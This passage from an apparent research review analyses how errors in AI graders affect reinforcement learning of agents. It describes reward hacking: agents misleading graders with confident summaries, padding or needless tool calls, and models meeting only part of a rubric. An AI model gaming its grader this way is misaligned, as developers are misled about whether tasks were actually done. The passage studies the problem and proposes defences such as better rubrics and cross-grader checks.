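More accurate rewards led to better agents. However, the rule-based rewards had an advantage because the same rules scored the final test. An agent trained on them could learn to fit any mistakes in the rules.

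GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate but made different errors. Based on the published figures, GPT-5.2 accepted about 3% of failures and 76% of successes, while Qwen accepted about 14% of failures and 94% of successes. The agent trained with GPT-5.2 reached a higher best score than the one trained with Qwen, which may mean that false acceptances do more harm in training than false rejections. But the two agents tied at the end of training, so Wang and colleagues call the result suggestive. Rad and colleagues' formula also predicts little difference here. By that formula, the two graders provide about equal training signals when 35% of attempts succeed, and GPT-5.2 has an advantage only when success is rarer.

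The published computing time implies one training run per reward. The experiment's three seeds varied the test tasks, so they don't measure how much the results would change if the researchers retrained the agents.

### Errors that the agent can influence

The analysis of random errors fails if the agent can change the grader's error rate. Suppose an agent succeeds in 10% of runs, and the grader passes 90% of successful runs (r = 0.9) and 10% of failed ones (f = 0.1). The average reward is 0.18. If the agent learns to end every run with a confident summary, and this raises f to 0.3, the average reward doubles to 0.36 although the agent is no better at the task. If f had stayed at 0.1, the agent would have needed a success rate of about 33% to earn the same reward.

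The incentive to mislead the grader is strongest when success is rare. Raising the false acceptance rate by one point adds 1 − s points to the average reward, while raising the success rate by one point adds r − f. For this grader at a 2% success rate, the gains are 0.98 and 0.8 points, so misleading the grader raises the average reward more than an equal improvement in the work does. Misleading the grader may also be easier to learn, since a persuasive summary can mislead it on many different tasks.

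Training could exploit graders' weaknesses in this way. *OSReward* (2026), a test of graders for computer-using agents, found that the graders' main error was accepting incomplete tasks, and that their verdicts depended more on the agent's text than on the screenshots. Training could also reward needless tool calls, which some graders mistake for effort, and padding.

Scale AI's *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows this happening in training, though on medical and scientific answers rather than agent runs. The researchers trained models with one grader and then graded their answers with three leading models from different families. When the training grader was weak, its scores rose a lot, but the other graders' scores didn't rise as much, and the gap grew during training. The models learned to meet only part of a multi-part criterion, or to mention roughly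 the right topic. Peng and colleagues' graders made a similar mistake when they accepted partial evidence, so testing a grader on fixed work can reveal errors that models will later learn to exploit in training.

A stronger grader reduced the problem but didn't remove it, because the rubrics left out some important faults. Graders with the rubric preferred the trained model, while graders without it preferred the original.

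Better rubrics can help in both training and testing. For research reports, *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trained a model to write a separate rubric for each question. Agents trained with these rubrics scored higher than agents trained with general rubrics or rubrics written by GPT-5. *DR Tulu* (2025) bases its rubrics on search results and updates them as the agent changes, which could make it harder for the agent to keep exploiting the same weakness.

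Developers can also reduce the agent's influence on the verdict by withholding its reasoning from the grader. In Wang and colleagues' tests with three screenshots per run, this lowered GPT-5 mini's accuracy by 1.7 points and left Qwen's unchanged. The agent could no longer mislead the grader by writing that it had succeeded, though it could still do so through what appears on the screen.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) checks for exploitation during training by grading the agent's answers to new tasks every 20 steps, using both the training grader and a stronger model from another family. It tracks the share of criteria that the training grader accepts and the stronger one rejects. If that share rises along with the reward, the agent is probably learning to exploit the training grader's errors. The check can miss errors that both graders make, so a developer would still need people or a program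 to check some of the runs.
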